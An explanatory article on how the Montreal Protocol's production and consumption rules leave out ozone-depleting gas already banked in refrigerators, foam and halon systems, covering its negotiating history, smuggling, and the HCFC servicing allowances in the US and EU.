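# How the Montreal Protocol treats ozone-depleting substances already in equipment

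## Ozone-depleting substances and the treaty that phased them out

The Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer is an international treaty in which governments agreed to cut, and later to end, the manufacture of gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Delegates signed it in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. In 2009 it became the first environmental treaty that every country had ratified.

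Ozone-depleting gases went into refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam, spray cans and fire extinguishers. The treaty restricts how much new gas countries make and trade, but it does not require anyone to give up gas already in a working machine or the insulation in a wall. Scientists use the term "bank" for all gas that has been made but has not yet escaped, whether it is in equipment, foam, cylinders or stockpiles.

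### How the gases reach the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground, and even there it makes up only a few thousand molecules in every billion. At ground-level pressure, all the ozone in the atmosphere would form a layer about three millimetres thick. Ozone absorbs most of the Sun's UV-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. The figures come from *20 Questions and Answers*, a primer on the website of the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

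Ozone-depleting substances contain chlorine or bromine. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which consist of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere, which made them attractive as refrigerants. Halons contain bromine and put out fires, so users installed them to protect large computer rooms, military hardware and aircraft engines. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, resemble CFCs but also contain hydrogen, which makes them less stable. One of them, HCFC-22, has cooled homes since the 1940s. In the 1990s manufacturers expanded its use and developed other HCFCs to replace CFCs.

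The inertness that suited CFCs to refrigeration also allows them to reach the stratosphere. CFCs that leak from a refrigerator do not dissolve in rain, and almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. Winds spread them around the globe, and over some years rising air carries them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them apart and free their chlorine. Most HCFC molecules never reach the stratosphere, because their hydrogen lets other chemicals in the lower atmosphere destroy them first.

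A free chlorine atom (Cl) removes ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so a single atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Bromine acts in a similar way and is about 60 times as effective per atom.

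Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in "reservoir" compounds that do not destroy ozone. Over Antarctica, however, the winter air cools below about −78°C, thin clouds form, and reactions on the cloud particles turn the reservoir compounds into chlorine monoxide (ClO). When sunlight returns in spring, ozone can disappear at 2 to 3 per cent a day. This loss is the ozone hole, which British researchers reported in 1985. Destruction stops only when air sinks out of the stratosphere and rain washes the chlorine and bromine away.

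That removal is slow. A gas's lifetime is the time in which about 63 per cent of it disappears, and for the main ozone-depleting substances it ranges from about one year to about a century. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a report for the treaty's parties on the website of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, puts the lifetime of CFC-12, once a common refrigerant, at more than 100 years. More than a third of any CFC-12 that leaks out in 2026 will still be in the air in 2126.

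### How fast each use lets the gas go

The delay between making an ozone-depleting substance and releasing it depends on the product. The propellant in a spray can comes out with the paint or deodorant, so nearly all of it reaches the air within a year or two of manufacture. Solvents were also released quickly, because factories used them to clean metal parts and electronic components, and the liquid evaporated. For such uses, limiting production has nearly the same effect as limiting emissions.

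Cooling equipment holds its refrigerant for years. The refrigerant circulates in a closed circuit, evaporating to take in heat and condensing to give it off, and is not used up. It escapes through worn seals and cracked joints, or all at once when someone vents the circuit or crushes the machine for scrap. A household refrigerator, with its factory-sealed circuit, may keep most of its refrigerant until its owner throws it out. A supermarket system with long pipes and many joints leaks steadily and needs topping up.

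Insulating foam leaks even more slowly. Manufacturers used CFC-11 to blow bubbles in liquid plastic, and much of the gas stayed in the bubbles when the plastic set. It seeps out over decades, or faster if a demolition crew breaks up the foam. The gas in foam is far harder to collect than the refrigerant in a chiller (the large cooling machine in an office block or factory), which a technician can drain.

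A halon system may release nothing during its working life, because the gas stays under pressure in a cylinder unless there is a leak, a test or a real discharge. Emissions can therefore continue long after production ends. Developed countries stopped making halons at the start of 1994, yet the atmospheric concentration of halon 1301, one of the two most abundant halons, was 19 per cent higher in 2020 than in 1999. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this persistence to continued small releases and the gas's long lifetime.

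### Two measures of potency

Regulators compare gases by their ozone depletion potential (ODP) because a kilogram of one can destroy far more ozone than a kilogram of another. To calculate a gas's ODP, scientists model the ozone loss from its steady emission and divide it by the loss from the same mass of CFC-11, which therefore has an ODP of 1.

Nearly all of these gases also trap heat. The corresponding measure, global warming potential, compares the warming from a kilogram of gas, here over 100 years, with that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Multiplying a mass of gas by this number gives its CO₂-equivalent, the mass of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The annexes to *The Montreal Protocol* give official values for both measures.

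| Gas | Typical use | Ozone depletion potential | Global warming potential (100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Insulating foam, large chillers | 1.0 | 4,750 |
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators, car air conditioners | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | Home air conditioners | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| Halon 1301 | Fixed fire systems | 10.0 | none listed |

These values let governments add up amounts of different gases. On the ozone scale, 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 counts as 5.5 tonnes, and 100 tonnes of halon 1301 counts as 1,000. On the climate scale, 100 kilograms of CFC-12 is equivalent to 1,090 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

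Equal masses of CFC-11 and CFC-12 have the same potential to deplete ozone, but CFC-12 warms the climate more than twice as much. Replacing CFC-12 with the same mass of HCFC-22 cuts the potential ozone damage by about 95 per cent but the potential warming by only about 83 per cent. HCFC-22 still has 1,810 times the warming effect of the same mass of carbon dioxide.

The table gives no warming value for halon 1301, although halons do warm the climate. Under a note to the annexes, a missing warming value counts as zero in the treaty's accounting until the parties add one. The official ozone values are estimates that the parties may revise, and current scientific figures differ from some of them.

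### The phase-out

In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs might threaten the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. The Montreal Protocol added modest limits two years later. It required a 50 per cent cut in CFC production and consumption by 1998 and a freeze for halons. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

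Later projections showed that the 1987 limits, even with the stricter ones that followed in 1990, would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. The 1992 terms were the first under which projected levels began to fall. With no treaty, and emissions growing by 3 per cent a year, the combined load would have reached nearly ten times its 1980 level by the mid-2050s.

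The parties could tighten the terms quickly because the treaty lets them do so in two ways. An amendment can add gases or duties, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the schedule for a gas already on the list and binds every party without further ratification. In London in 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out of the most damaging gases, by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones. In Copenhagen in 1992 they made the developed countries' deadlines earlier and set the first limits on HCFCs.

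Developing countries that consume little of these gases per person have their own deadlines under Article 5 of the treaty, so officials call them Article 5 parties. The halon and CFC dates below for developed countries follow *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, a table from SARDC, a southern African research centre.

| Gas | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Halons | Production ends at the start of 1994 | Production ends in 2010 |
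| CFCs | Production ends at the start of 1996 | Production ends in 2010 |
| HCFCs | Nearly all production ends by 2020 | Freeze in 2013, nearly all production ends by 2030 |
| HFCs | Reductions from 2019 | Freeze from 2024 for most, then reductions |

The HCFC dates come from a 2007 adjustment that brought the end of production forward by about a decade. HCFCs had always been a stopgap that let manufacturers abandon CFCs before better replacements existed, but this left a new generation of equipment containing gases that the parties also meant to ban. The chlorine that HCFCs carry into the stratosphere rose by 185 per cent between 1993 and 2020.

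Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, came next. They contain no chlorine or bromine, so their ozone depletion potential is zero, but many are strong greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, has a warming potential of 1,430. In Kigali in 2016 the parties agreed to limit HFCs too, the first group of gases they had controlled purely to protect the climate. The Kigali Amendment reduces HFCs but does not eliminate them, and the Ozone Secretariat expects global use to fall by 80 to 85 per cent by 2047. More than 170 countries had ratified the amendment by February 2026. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary.

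### The panels and the fund

Expert panels have advised the parties since 1990. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and the gases in the atmosphere. About 230 scientists from 30 countries worked on its 2022 report. The panel has released an executive summary of its 2026 report and plans to release the full report at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) assesses which substitutes work, what they cost, and whether a country's request for an exemption has merit.

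Developed countries contribute to the Multilateral Fund, which pays for Article 5 parties to switch to other gases and equipment. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

### The gas that stayed behind

At the same meeting, Meg Seki, who heads the Secretariat, told delegates that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure covers new production and consumption, not what is still in old equipment. Emissions fell by less, almost 80 per cent between 1987 and 2022. The remaining emissions come partly from HCFCs that factories are still allowed to make, from leaks at chemical plants that use ozone-depleting substances as raw material, and from the bank.

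When factories stopped making ozone-depleting substances, owners could lawfully keep existing chillers running and leave foam in walls and halon cylinders in place. Thirty years after the developed countries' CFC deadline, many governments do not know how much of the gas remains in their territory. The Multilateral Fund is now helping 127 Article 5 countries draw up inventories of used or unwanted gas and plans for collecting it.

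## What the treaty counts and what it leaves out

Governments know so little about the gas in old equipment partly because the treaty never required them to count it. A country that joined had to report how much of each gas it had produced, imported and exported in 1986, the base year for the first limits, and then send in new figures every year. Article 7 of the 1987 text, printed in the *Official Journal of the European Communities* (1988), requires no data on the gas in refrigerators, walls or fire systems. From early returns covering 66 countries and the European Economic Community (EEC), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated world consumption in 1986 at about 1,149,000 tonnes. That figure covers one year's supply and excludes gas made in earlier years that had not yet leaked.

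### Three definitions

UNEP publishes the treaty article by article, along with the decisions the parties take at their meetings. The treaty's limits depend on three definitions in *Article 1*.

A controlled substance is any gas on the treaty's lists, alone or in a mixture, unless it is "in a manufactured product other than a container" for transporting or storing it. Production is the amount a country makes, minus both the amount it destroys by methods the parties have approved and the amount it uses up entirely as raw material (feedstock) for other chemicals. Recycled and reused gas does not count as production. Consumption is this production figure plus imports minus exports.

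Under the treaty, consumption means new supply reaching a country, whether anyone then uses, stores or spills it. A leak from an office building's chiller therefore does not count as consumption, and neither does a technician topping it up. The treaty does not treat CFC-12 inside a running refrigerator as a controlled substance. It does control CFC-12 in a warehouse cylinder, but storing it adds nothing to the annual figures because storage is not production, import or export.

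*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in its text as adjusted to 2007, sets its limits in nine control articles, numbered 2A to 2I, one for each family of gases. All take much the same form, requiring a party to keep its "calculated level" of consumption, and of production if it has factories, below a given share of an earlier year's level, or at zero. "Calculated" means weighted by ozone depletion potential. None of the nine forbids anyone to own a CFC chiller, run it, refill it with gas from another machine or let it leak.

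Two clauses come closer to covering gas already in equipment. UNEP's *Article 2F* requires parties to "endeavour" to limit HCFCs to applications for which no better alternative is available, but attaches no figure to this duty. UNEP's *Article 2J*, on HFCs, requires parties to ensure that HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making HCFCs or HFCs, is destroyed as far as practicable. This emissions duty applies to chemical plants, not to gas in equipment.

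No treaty rule applied to existing equipment, so it needed no exemption and there was never anything to renew. The treaty's exemptions have conditions. The parties must agree that a use is essential before anyone may make new gas for it, and the small allowance for servicing HCFC equipment ends in 2030.

Under Article 2, an adjustment can change only the ozone depletion potentials and the limits on production and consumption. On that wording, a limit on leaks from equipment would need an amendment, which governments would then have to ratify. A single government can act sooner, because Article 2 also allows any party to adopt stricter measures than the treaty requires.

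The treaty's stated aim was wider than its definitions. In the 1987 preamble, the parties said they were determined to control "total global emissions" of these substances. Two years later, in UNEP's *Decision I/12G*, they described the treaty's purpose as a significant reduction in the production and use of CFCs and halons. But the articles on those gases limit neither emissions nor use.

### A worked example

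Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-12 in a year, destroys 10 tonnes by an approved method and turns 5 tonnes into other chemicals. It also imports 20 tonnes in cylinders and exports 30.

| Event | Tonnes | Effect on consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Factories make new gas | 100 | +100 |
| A plant destroys gas | 10 | −10 |
| Chemical works use gas as feedstock | 5 | −5 |
| Traders import gas in cylinders | 20 | +20 |
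| Traders export gas in cylinders | 30 | −30 |
| Technicians refill old units with recovered gas | 40 | 0 |
| Gas leaks from equipment | 500 | 0 |
| **Consumption** | | **75** |

Production is 100 − 10 − 5 = 85 tonnes, and consumption is 85 + 20 − 30 = 75 tonnes. CFC-12 has an ozone depletion potential of 1, so the calculated level is also 75. If the country's limit is 80, it complies, even though its equipment released more than six times as much gas as it consumed. The calculated level would still be 75 if the owners had prevented the entire leak.

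Since 1993 a country has not been allowed to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so if the 30 tonnes had gone to such a country, consumption would be 105 tonnes. UNEP's *Article 1*, as signed in 1987, did not deduct feedstock, so consumption under that version would be 80 tonnes. The parties took feedstock out of the count in 1989, in UNEP's *Decision I/12B*, and also agreed there that gas recovered or recycled from earlier use does not count as "produced". Both rules are now in the article itself. Consumption can also be negative. A country with no factories that sells 30 tonnes of unused gas from an old stockpile to another party has a consumption of minus 30 tonnes.

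### Four hard cases

The Montreal Protocol does not count refrigerant that is already inside an imported air conditioner. Under UNEP's *Decision I/12A*, which the parties adopted at their first meeting in 1989, a gas counts if a person must transfer it from its container into something else before using it, because the container is then only packaging. The gas does not count if releasing it from the container is itself the use, as with a spray can or a fire extinguisher, because the container is then part of a product. The decision also lists refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps as products. A cylinder holding only 0.4 kilograms of refrigerant can be a bulk container, while an industrial refrigerating plant is a product however much gas it holds.

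A country that imports 10,000 air conditioners, each containing a kilogram of HCFC-22, adds nothing to its consumption under the treaty. If it imports the same 10 tonnes in cylinders, it must add 10 tonnes. The country where the air conditioners were filled counts their gas as its own consumption, but the gas will leak in the importing country, whose figures never included it.

Before the treaty existed, a paper by Ingrid Kokeritz of Sweden proposed limiting each country's "net use" of CFCs, a measure that added the gas in imported products and subtracted the gas in exported ones. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), on a meeting of experts in Leesburg, Virginia, summarises the paper. If the country in the worked example also imported equipment containing 12 tonnes and exported equipment containing 2, its net use would be 85 tonnes instead of 75. Participants found "use"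 confusing and suggested "consumption" instead. The treaty uses "consumption", but its formula leaves out the gas in imported and exported products.

Article 4 required the parties to list products containing the original controlled gases and to ban imports of those products from countries outside the treaty, though a party could opt out by objecting to the list. The ban does not cover trade between parties, so a government that does not want second-hand CFC refrigerators from another party has to keep them out by its own law.

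Decision I/12A treats any foam that contains a controlled substance, or was made with one, as a product. The CFC-11 in wall foam was therefore counted only once, as new supply in the country where the foam was made. The treaty does not count anything that happens to it afterwards, including any release when a demolition crew breaks up the panels.

Ozone-depleting refrigerant that a technician drains from a chiller into a recovery cylinder becomes a controlled substance again, because Decision I/12A applies that term to any amount outside a "use system". The recovered refrigerant does not count as production. The parties had more trouble deciding how to treat recovered refrigerant that crosses a border.

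In 1989 they decided to count used gas exactly like new gas. A country that imported 40 tonnes of cleaned CFC-12 to keep old chillers going had to add 40 tonnes to its consumption, and the exporter could subtract 40. In 1992 they reversed this. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/24*, trade in used gas stays out of the consumption figures provided that countries report it, apart from one exception for setting developing countries' baselines. The decision also fixed the vocabulary that the trade still uses:

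- Recovery is collecting gas from equipment during servicing or before disposal, and storing it.
- Recycling is reusing recovered gas after basic cleaning such as filtering and drying, often on the same site.
- Reclamation is reprocessing it, for instance by distillation, to a specified standard, often at a central plant.

The new rule removed a penalty on reuse, since imports of used gas no longer counted against a country's allowance for new gas. It also gave sellers a financial reason to label new gas as used. In 1994 the parties restated, in UNEP's *Decision VI/19*, that only gas that had actually been used could be left out of the count. They asked exporters to label it correctly and to name the firm it came from. Article 4B later required each party to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed gas, so shipments exempt from the limits still need a licence.

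Decision IV/24, the parties' most direct early statement about leaks, urges but does not require them to recover gas from commercial and industrial cooling equipment, vehicle air conditioners, fire protection systems and solvent-cleaning machines, and to minimise leakage from commercial and industrial cooling systems. It does not list household refrigerators or building foam.

Of everything that can happen to old gas, only destruction changes a country's production figure. The 1987 definition already subtracted destroyed gas, and UNEP's *Decision I/12F* (1989) defines a destruction process as one that permanently transforms or decomposes all or a significant portion of the gas. The deduction works as a credit toward new production. Suppose the country in the worked example has a production limit of 85 tonnes, and the 10 tonnes it destroyed came out of scrapped chillers. It can then make 100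 tonnes of new gas, instead of the 90 it could make without the destruction.

The definition applies regardless of when the destroyed gas was made or whether it ever counted towards a limit. A country can therefore make more new gas by destroying gas from the 1970s that no limit ever covered. The wording alone would also allow this after phase-out, when the limit is zero, so a country could make 10 tonnes if it destroyed 10 tonnes. If the old gas would have escaped anyway, the atmosphere ends up no worse off in the long run, but it benefits only if the country leaves its credit unused.

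### Why the negotiators limited production

Negotiators knew that equipment held gas that would leak. At their first session on the protocol, in Geneva in December 1986, they argued over whether to limit emissions or production. Canada proposed capping each country's emissions, with shares based mostly on national income and partly on population. Sweden also wanted to limit emissions, while the EEC preferred to limit production. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) summarises the exchange without naming most of the speakers.

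The two sides were closer than their terms suggest. The United States proposal defined emissions as "adjusted production", which was bulk production minus exports plus imports minus the amount destroyed. This matches the treaty's definition of consumption almost word for word. In the worked example, it gives 80 tonnes, or 75 after subtracting feedstock. Canada's expert defended a similar shortcut by arguing that any CFC that was not destroyed would eventually reach the atmosphere.

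The best defence of the treaty's definitions is the assumption that all the gas eventually escapes. If so, a limit on new supply already limits emissions, and a separate limit on leaks would count the same gas twice. This defence has two weaknesses. Gas made before the limits began never counted against any limit, and countries get no credit for preventing escape except by destroying the gas. A country that keeps its refrigerant in leak-tight equipment for 30 years is treated the same as one that lets it all escape in the first summer.

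Administrative convenience also mattered, and the evidence for this predates the treaty. In a paper on the EEC's approach prepared for the Leesburg workshop, David Pearce, an economist at University College London, argued that a production cap was easier to monitor because there were few producers, while bans on particular uses were harder to administer because there were so many consumers. In a modelling paper, Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute added that under such bans producers could sell the same gas to another industry. He projected about 14 parts per billion of chlorine in the atmosphere in 2075 with no controls, between 12 and 14 with limits on uses such as aerosols and foam, and 7 with production capped at its 1984 level.

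Both papers compare ways of restricting new gas, so neither comparison is evidence against a duty to collect old gas, which could fall on servicing firms and scrapyards instead of on every household. Switzerland's delegate told the Geneva session that the country was already limiting CFC emissions from technical installations. Kokeritz, arguing the opposite case to Pearce, wrote that producers only respond to demand, while users can improve equipment, recover the gas or eventually destroy it.

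Several experts in Geneva liked the idea of an emission limit but thought it impractical, because the delay between production and release prevented an accurate estimate of emissions. Another delegation said that Canada's plan would require many new national laws. Governments would have to deal with trade in products as well as bulk gas, and estimate the CFCs in products already in use, which would eventually add to emissions. The delegation argued that if the matter was urgent, regulating production was the pragmatic course. These remarks are the clearest sign in the 1986 documents that negotiators considered the bank, which they set aside as hard to measure and slow to legislate for.

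Canada's expert replied that the delay was insignificant beside the time CFCs spend in the atmosphere. That is roughly right for the total damage to the ozone layer, since a gas that lasts a century does much the same damage whether it escapes this year or in 15 years. But the gas can be collected only during that delay, before it escapes. A country can also require scrap dealers to drain chillers before crushing them, even if its national total is uncertain.

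Political acceptability is harder to judge. Production limits were not an easy compromise in 1986. One delegate said his country could not accept them as the basis for a protocol, and warned that a freeze at 1986 levels would give existing producers a monopoly. An expert from a developing country feared that production limits would stop poorer countries from ever making their own CFCs, and another thought Canada's emission shares were unfair to low-income countries. The treaty partly meets these complaints by limiting consumption as well as production, so a country without factories has its own limit and can fill it with imports. These disputes were about which countries would bear the limits, and they are not evidence that anyone feared a revolt by refrigerator owners. The politics of 1987 also cannot explain why the parties later tightened the limits repeatedly and added whole new families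 of gases, but never added a duty to stop leaks from equipment.

Avoiding the early scrapping of working equipment seems an obvious motive in hindsight, but it would explain only half the omission. A ban on running CFC chillers would have forced hospitals, food stores and office blocks to replace machines with decades of life left. A rule could instead have let owners keep their chillers until they wore out, while requiring them to repair leaks and pay someone to drain the machines at the end. Participants at Leesburg discussed the cost of sudden cuts, and a paper by Stephen Andersen of the US Environmental Protection Agency warned against wasting capital, though it meant the producers' capital. Nobody in the Geneva report proposes that owners give up equipment, so nobody had to argue against it.

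The documents of 1986 give the least support to the idea that negotiators ignored the bank because they thought it too small to matter. They come closest to it in discussing halons. At Leesburg the consultant Michael Gibbs said that halons had a relatively small effect, partly because factories made little of them and partly because they stay in products for long periods and users recover them. John Hoffman of the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed and stressed their importance. In Geneva a group of scientists used 1985 emissions to estimate the halons' effect at about 10 per cent of that of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Because it was based on one year's emissions, the estimate left out gas still in cylinders, which was a large part of the halon problem.

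For CFCs, by contrast, the negotiators expected the gas in products to reach the air. The Geneva report contains no estimate of how much CFC was in products, and scientists have since revised their estimates of the CFC bank upwards. The parties took up the management of halon banks in 1992, but the first decision in UNEP's *Decisions on Destruction, Disposal and Management of Banks* whose title covers banks of ozone-depleting substances in general dates from 2008. In *Decision XXXVII/3* (November 2025, available on Ecolex), the parties asked their technical panel to estimate how much used and unwanted refrigerant exists worldwide and to report to their 2027 meeting.

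## Servicing old equipment after production ends

A machine that has lost too much refrigerant stops cooling, so an owner who wants to keep it has to find more. Once factories stop making the gas, a refill can come from four places:

- virgin gas that factories made before the deadline and dealers kept in stock
- virgin gas that factories make afterwards under a small allowance for servicing, called the servicing tail
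- gas that technicians have recovered from other machines
- gas that smugglers bring in from a country where production continues.

The owner of a chiller cannot tell whether its CFC-12 is stockpiled, recovered, smuggled or tail gas. The molecule is the same, and reclaimed gas by definition meets the standard of new gas. Regulators care about the source because tail gas and most smuggled gas add to the amount in the world, while stockpiled and recovered gas already exist.

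### CFCs: a deadline without a servicing allowance

The CFC limit for developed countries fell to zero on 1 January 1996, and *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* gave them no allowance for servicing. They could get new CFCs only by persuading the parties that a use was essential. Otherwise, owners of CFC chillers and cars with CFC air conditioning had to rely on stockpiled and recovered gas.

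Some CFC production remained legal, however. Factories in developed countries could keep making CFCs to meet the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 parties. Each year they could make up to the average annual amount they had made for that purpose from 1995 to 1997. This limit fell to 80 per cent of the average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. Article 5 parties could also run their own factories until 2010. CFC-12 production was therefore legal for 14 years during which nobody could supply American garages with it as new refrigerant.

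The United States taxed new CFCs to discourage their use before the phaseout deadline. Congress passed the tax in 1989, and from 1 January 1990 manufacturers and importers paid it on each pound, weighted by ozone depletion potential. The rate for CFC-12 began at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 in 1995. Gas recovered and recycled within the United States was exempt, which gave reclaimers a price advantage equal to the tax.

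A tax that rises on a known date encourages dealers to buy early and sell later at the higher price. Congress dealt with this by also taxing stocks. When the rate went up on 1 January, anyone holding the gas for sale or for use in manufacturing owed the difference between the old rate and the new one. A wholesaler with 10 tonnes of CFC-12 (about 22,000 pounds) at the start of 1995, when the rate rose by a dollar a pound, owed about $22,000. The charge applied to gas in warehouses that was no longer counted in the treaty's yearly figures, but not to refrigerant already in equipment such as refrigerators and cars.

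### Smuggling and the licensing system

The tax and the deadline made smuggling profitable. The 1995 tax on a standard 30-pound cylinder of CFC-12 was about $160, which a smuggler could keep or share with the buyer. Estimates from the time put illegal imports into the United States at roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. Nobody could check these estimates directly, because seizure records cover only what customs officers caught. At the lower figure, smugglers would have avoided about $118 million in tax a year.

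Much of the smuggled gas came from Russia, which missed the 1996 deadline, and some from developing countries where production was still legal. Smugglers declared cylinders as a different refrigerant, or as cargo in transit through Miami to Latin America, and then sold them in Florida. They also labelled virgin gas as recycled. Trade in used gas had not counted towards consumption since 1992, so a false label could make a banned import look legal. Federal agencies in Miami investigated the illegal trade in Operation Cool Breeze, and courts convicted importers of smuggling, tax evasion and making false customs declarations.

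The parties added two articles to the Protocol in Montreal in 1997. One of them, Article 4B, requires each party to license imports and exports of both new and used gas, so traders can no longer avoid licensing by calling the gas recycled. Parties had until 2000 to set up their licensing systems, or until three months after the article took effect for that party if that was later. Article 5 parties could wait until 2005 to license HCFCs. Article 4B does not require the exporting and importing governments to compare their licences, and a licence does not prove what is in the cylinder.

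If a country is still making a gas for its own market after its deadline, despite having taken all practicable steps to stop, Article 4A requires it to ban exports of used, recycled and reclaimed supplies of that gas, except for destruction. The rule makes sense because new gas is easiest to pass off as recycled in a country that still makes it.

Some national rules go further. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires anyone importing used gas for reuse to petition it first and document where the gas came from. In a 2020 rule, the EPA also banned the sale of any ozone-depleting substance that the seller knows, or has reason to know, entered the country illegally. The ban puts some of the legal risk on distributors, who are easier to find than smugglers.

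### The servicing tail for HCFCs

When the parties brought forward the HCFC deadlines in 2007, they kept an allowance for servicing old equipment. Developed countries had to cut their consumption to zero in 2020, except that each may consume up to 0.5 per cent of its baseline a year until the end of 2029. The US baseline is 15,240 tonnes weighted by ozone depletion potential (ODP tonnes), so its allowance is 76.2 ODP tonnes a year. That is equivalent to about 1,400 tonnes of HCFC-22, or 3,810 tonnes of HCFC-123, a refrigerant used in large chillers that does much less damage to ozone.

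Article 5 parties must reach zero in 2030, apart from a servicing allowance that averages 2.5 per cent of their baseline a year over ten years. Because the limit is an average, a country could lawfully consume all of its total for the decade, 25 per cent of one baseline year, in 2030. A developed country cannot do this, since its 0.5 per cent limit applies to each year separately.

Both servicing tails cover only equipment that existed on a set date, which is 1 January 2020 for developed countries and 1 January 2030 for Article 5 parties. Machines made after that date do not qualify. Refrigeration factories still used 24 per cent of the HCFCs that Article 5 countries consumed in 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), a campaign group's paper for the body that runs the Multilateral Fund. Any machine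 those factories finish before 2030 will qualify.

In 2018 the parties widened the list of permitted uses without raising the percentages. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* gives the new wording, which took effect in June 2019. Both tails now also cover the servicing of fire protection equipment that existed on the cut-off date, and two uses unrelated to servicing: solvents for making rocket engines and medical sprays for treating burns. The parties can also approve essential uses of HCFCs outside the tail, an option not in the 2007 text.

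The servicing tail is small compared with current demand in developing countries. The Environmental Investigation Agency puts servicing at 58 per cent of Article 5 countries' HCFC consumption in 2024, and at about 94 per cent excluding China. Total consumption was about 12,900 ODP tonnes, so servicing took roughly 7,500. The tail is 2.5 per cent of the combined baseline of about 35,800 ODP tonnes, or about 895 tonnes. Unless servicing demand falls by nearly nine-tenths by the 2030s, owners will need recovered or stockpiled gas, or will have to replace their machines.

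The group also warns that HCFC production in Article 5 countries has exceeded consumption in every year since 2014, by almost 20,000 ODP tonnes in all, which it calculates could supply 1.7 years of consumption at the 2025 limit. This gap is a poor measure of a stockpile because the treaty counts gas that a country makes and stores at home as consumption. The gap should mean that Article 5 countries had net exports, presumably to developed countries, or that some of the reports are wrong. Exports that no importing government recorded would be the worrying explanation, but the totals don't show how much of the gap they account for.

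In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* (2018), the parties urged countries to use recovered gas and existing stocks to reduce the need for new gas. They asked their technical panel to report in 2023 and 2027 on how much recovered and stockpiled gas is available. The decision also recalls an earlier promise to review in 2025 whether Article 5 parties need the 2.5 per cent.

### Refilling HCFC equipment in Europe and the United States

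From 1 January 2010 the European Union (EU) banned servicing refrigerators and air conditioners with virgin HCFCs, including gas bought years earlier. Recovered gas remained legal until 1 January 2015, when the EU banned refilling with any HCFC. Until then, a company that had given recovered gas only basic cleaning could put it back into equipment it serviced but could not sell it, and containers of reclaimed gas had to carry the name of the reclaiming plant.

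Owners could still run a machine that held its charge, but if it leaked, they had to convert it to another refrigerant or replace it. The EU had set both dates in a 2000 regulation, so owners had about ten years' warning of the first and nearly fifteen of the second.

The United States restricted the supply of HCFCs but let owners keep refilling old equipment. It phased out the most damaging HCFCs first. Since 2010, manufacturers have not been allowed to put virgin HCFC-22 into new appliances, and producers and importers needed yearly allowances to supply it for old ones. The EPA set the 2010 allowances at 80 per cent of the estimated servicing need and expected recovered gas to cover the rest. It planned for recovered gas to cover 29 per cent of the need by 2014.

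Companies challenged the plan's allocations, and in 2010 a federal court struck down part of the rule because it undid trades in allowances that the agency had already approved. The agency then cut the allowances for 2012 to 2014 but awarded extra ones to two of the companies, Arkema and Solvay. The trade paper ACHR News' *EPA Finalizes HCFC Allocations* reports that these added about 6.5 million pounds (2,900 tonnes) a year in 2013 and 2014.

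The EPA's next rule, published in the Federal Register (2014), describes the market for refill gas in unusual detail. The agency had estimated in 2012 that the industry held between 22,700 and 45,500 tonnes of HCFC-22. It then asked nine companies for figures, and they alone held 51,100 tonnes at the end of 2012 and 2,800 tonnes more a year later.

Many firms told the agency that this glut was hurting the trade in recovered gas. Some said the price of HCFC-22 had fallen by 50 to 60 per cent from its 2013 peak, less used gas was being returned, and technicians were venting more. One reclaimer said the price it could offer for used gas had dropped to as little as $1 a pound. Another, A-Gas RemTec, had stopped expanding its plant. These firms stood to gain from scarcer new gas, which weakens their evidence somewhat. Polar Technologies disagreed. Its analysis found no link between price and the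 amount reclaimed, because contractors hoard cylinders when prices rise.

The agency cut the HCFC-22 allowance from 23,100 tonnes in 2014 to about 10,000 in 2015, then by about 2,000 tonnes a year until it reached zero in 2020. The 2015 allowance was less than a quarter of the modelled servicing need. The allowances for 2015 through 2019 totalled about 30,000 tonnes, little more than half of what the nine companies already had in stock.

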